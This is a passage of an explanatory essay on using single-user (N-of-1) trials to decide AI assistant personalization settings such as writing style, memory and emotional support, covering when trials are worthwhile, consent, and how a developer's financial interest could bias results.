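Suppose personalization helps users by 1.5 points on average, as in the previous section. Without a trial, the project manager leaves it on. With a trial of ten pairs, she turns it off if her pooled estimate is negative. The trial's value depends on how much users really differ and how noisy her ratings are.

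| True standard deviation between users | Standard deviation of paired differences | Chance that the trial changes her choice | Average daily gain if it does | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1 | 19% | 0.9 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.6% | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 42% | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20 | 41% | 4.5 | 1.8 |

If the result holds for 105 working days after the trial, the total gain in the first row is about 18 points. But she loses an expected 15 points by spending ten days of the trial on the generic version, which leaves her only about 3 points for twenty evenings of record-keeping. In the last row, the total gain is about 190 points even though her ratings are noisy. If users barely differ, the trial isn't worthwhile even with precise ratings.

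A trial on one user is therefore worth running under four conditions:

- **Users plausibly differ a lot**, and she can't already tell which version suits her.
- **The effect appears quickly and fades quickly**, so that she can make many comparisons without much carryover.
- **The decision lasts** long enough to repay the effort.
- **Testing does tolerable harm**, both to her and to other people.

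De Carvalho and colleagues similarly recommend N-of-1 trials when doctors are uncertain which treatment is better. The PREEMPT follow-up suggests that the user should also write down, before the trial, what she will do after each possible result. If no result would make her switch personalization off, she can skip the trial.

Even a crude test can be worthwhile when a decision lasts for life. In another letter about PREEMPT, Smith, a physician with a disorder that certain foods can trigger, describes avoiding milk products for eight weeks. His symptoms disappeared, then returned when he ate dairy again. The test was unblinded and had only one reversal, but it cost little and spared him further endoscopies. The usual process of eliminating foods can require up to five endoscopies.

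### Writing style, memory and emotional support

Writing style easily meets most of the conditions, since people want different amounts of detail, a single reply shows the difference, and a poor choice does little harm. But a formal trial would often add little, because the user can see at once which style she prefers and can change the setting whenever she likes. If she is unsure, comparing about fifty unlabelled pairs of answers should reveal a strong preference. The pairs should include some long documents, because a style that reads well in a short email may become tiresome in a report.

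Memory is a better candidate for a full trial. In the memory experiment, people preferred answers with memory about as often as those without it, so the average gives a user little guidance. That even split doesn't prove that users differ, since the same person may want memory for some requests and not others. A user also has to let the developer store her history for as long as she uses memory. A trial with a frozen memory can show whether it helps her enough to justify that.

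Emotional support fails at least two of the conditions. In the experiment with warm and cold chatbots, attachment grew over a month even as the initial appeal of the warm versions faded, so an early rating could mislead. Dependence on an assistant may not fade when the user switches versions. Random switching could also take away a familiar source of support on a bad day, and a trial on one person is far too small to rule out rare but serious failures.

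A person in crisis should not take part in such an experiment. Someone who uses an assistant for everyday stress might safely compare two tones for the assistant, if she can stop at any time and has people to turn to. Showing that an assistant improves mental health requires larger trials with clinical supervision and long follow-up.

### Consent, and who runs the test

Kravitz and Duan describe an unresolved dispute about whether N-of-1 trials are medical care or research. On one view, a trial that only guides one patient's treatment is care, and the patient and clinician can agree to it themselves. A trial meant to produce knowledge about other patients is research, and needs the patient's written consent and an ethics board's approval. The distinction becomes unclear when researchers later combine the results of trials that patients ran for their own benefit.

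By this standard, a user who compares two sets of custom instructions is looking after her own affairs, while a developer that combines thousands of users' trials to estimate an average effect is doing research. The law may not draw this distinction, but it is a reasonable guide to how much protection users need.

As in SAMSON, the user can know which versions she may receive without knowing the order. The developer should also tell her what data it will keep, who will see her ratings, and how she can stop, and warn her that some days may go worse than usual. An other-user control, which uses an assistant adapted to someone else, needs that person's consent because it could reveal their private life. The developer could reduce this risk by using an invented profile or one with all personal details removed.

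Users can run some tests without the developer. *StudyMe* (Zenner, Böttinger and Konigorski, 2022) describes an app that guides people through designing and running their own health experiments. Similar software could randomize custom instructions and collect ratings. But many of the most useful tests, such as those that need the assistant's memory to be frozen, require the developer's cooperation.

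The developer also has a financial interest in the result. If personalization appears to work, users may stay longer, pay more and share more data. A developer could produce a favourable result without inventing data, by comparing the personalized version with a poor generic one, using time spent as the outcome, stopping the test when the difference looked large, or reporting results only to users whose results were positive.

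To guard against this, the developer could supply both versions while an independent organization decided in advance which outcome to measure and how to analyse it, held the random schedule and sent every user her result. Keeping the ratings on the user's own device, as the foundation-model proposal suggests, would protect her privacy but would not remove the conflict of interest if the developer also wrote the analysis software. The assistant under test should not explain the result to her either, because the volunteers who tested meditation and similar activities were guided more by their interpretation of the data than by the data itself.
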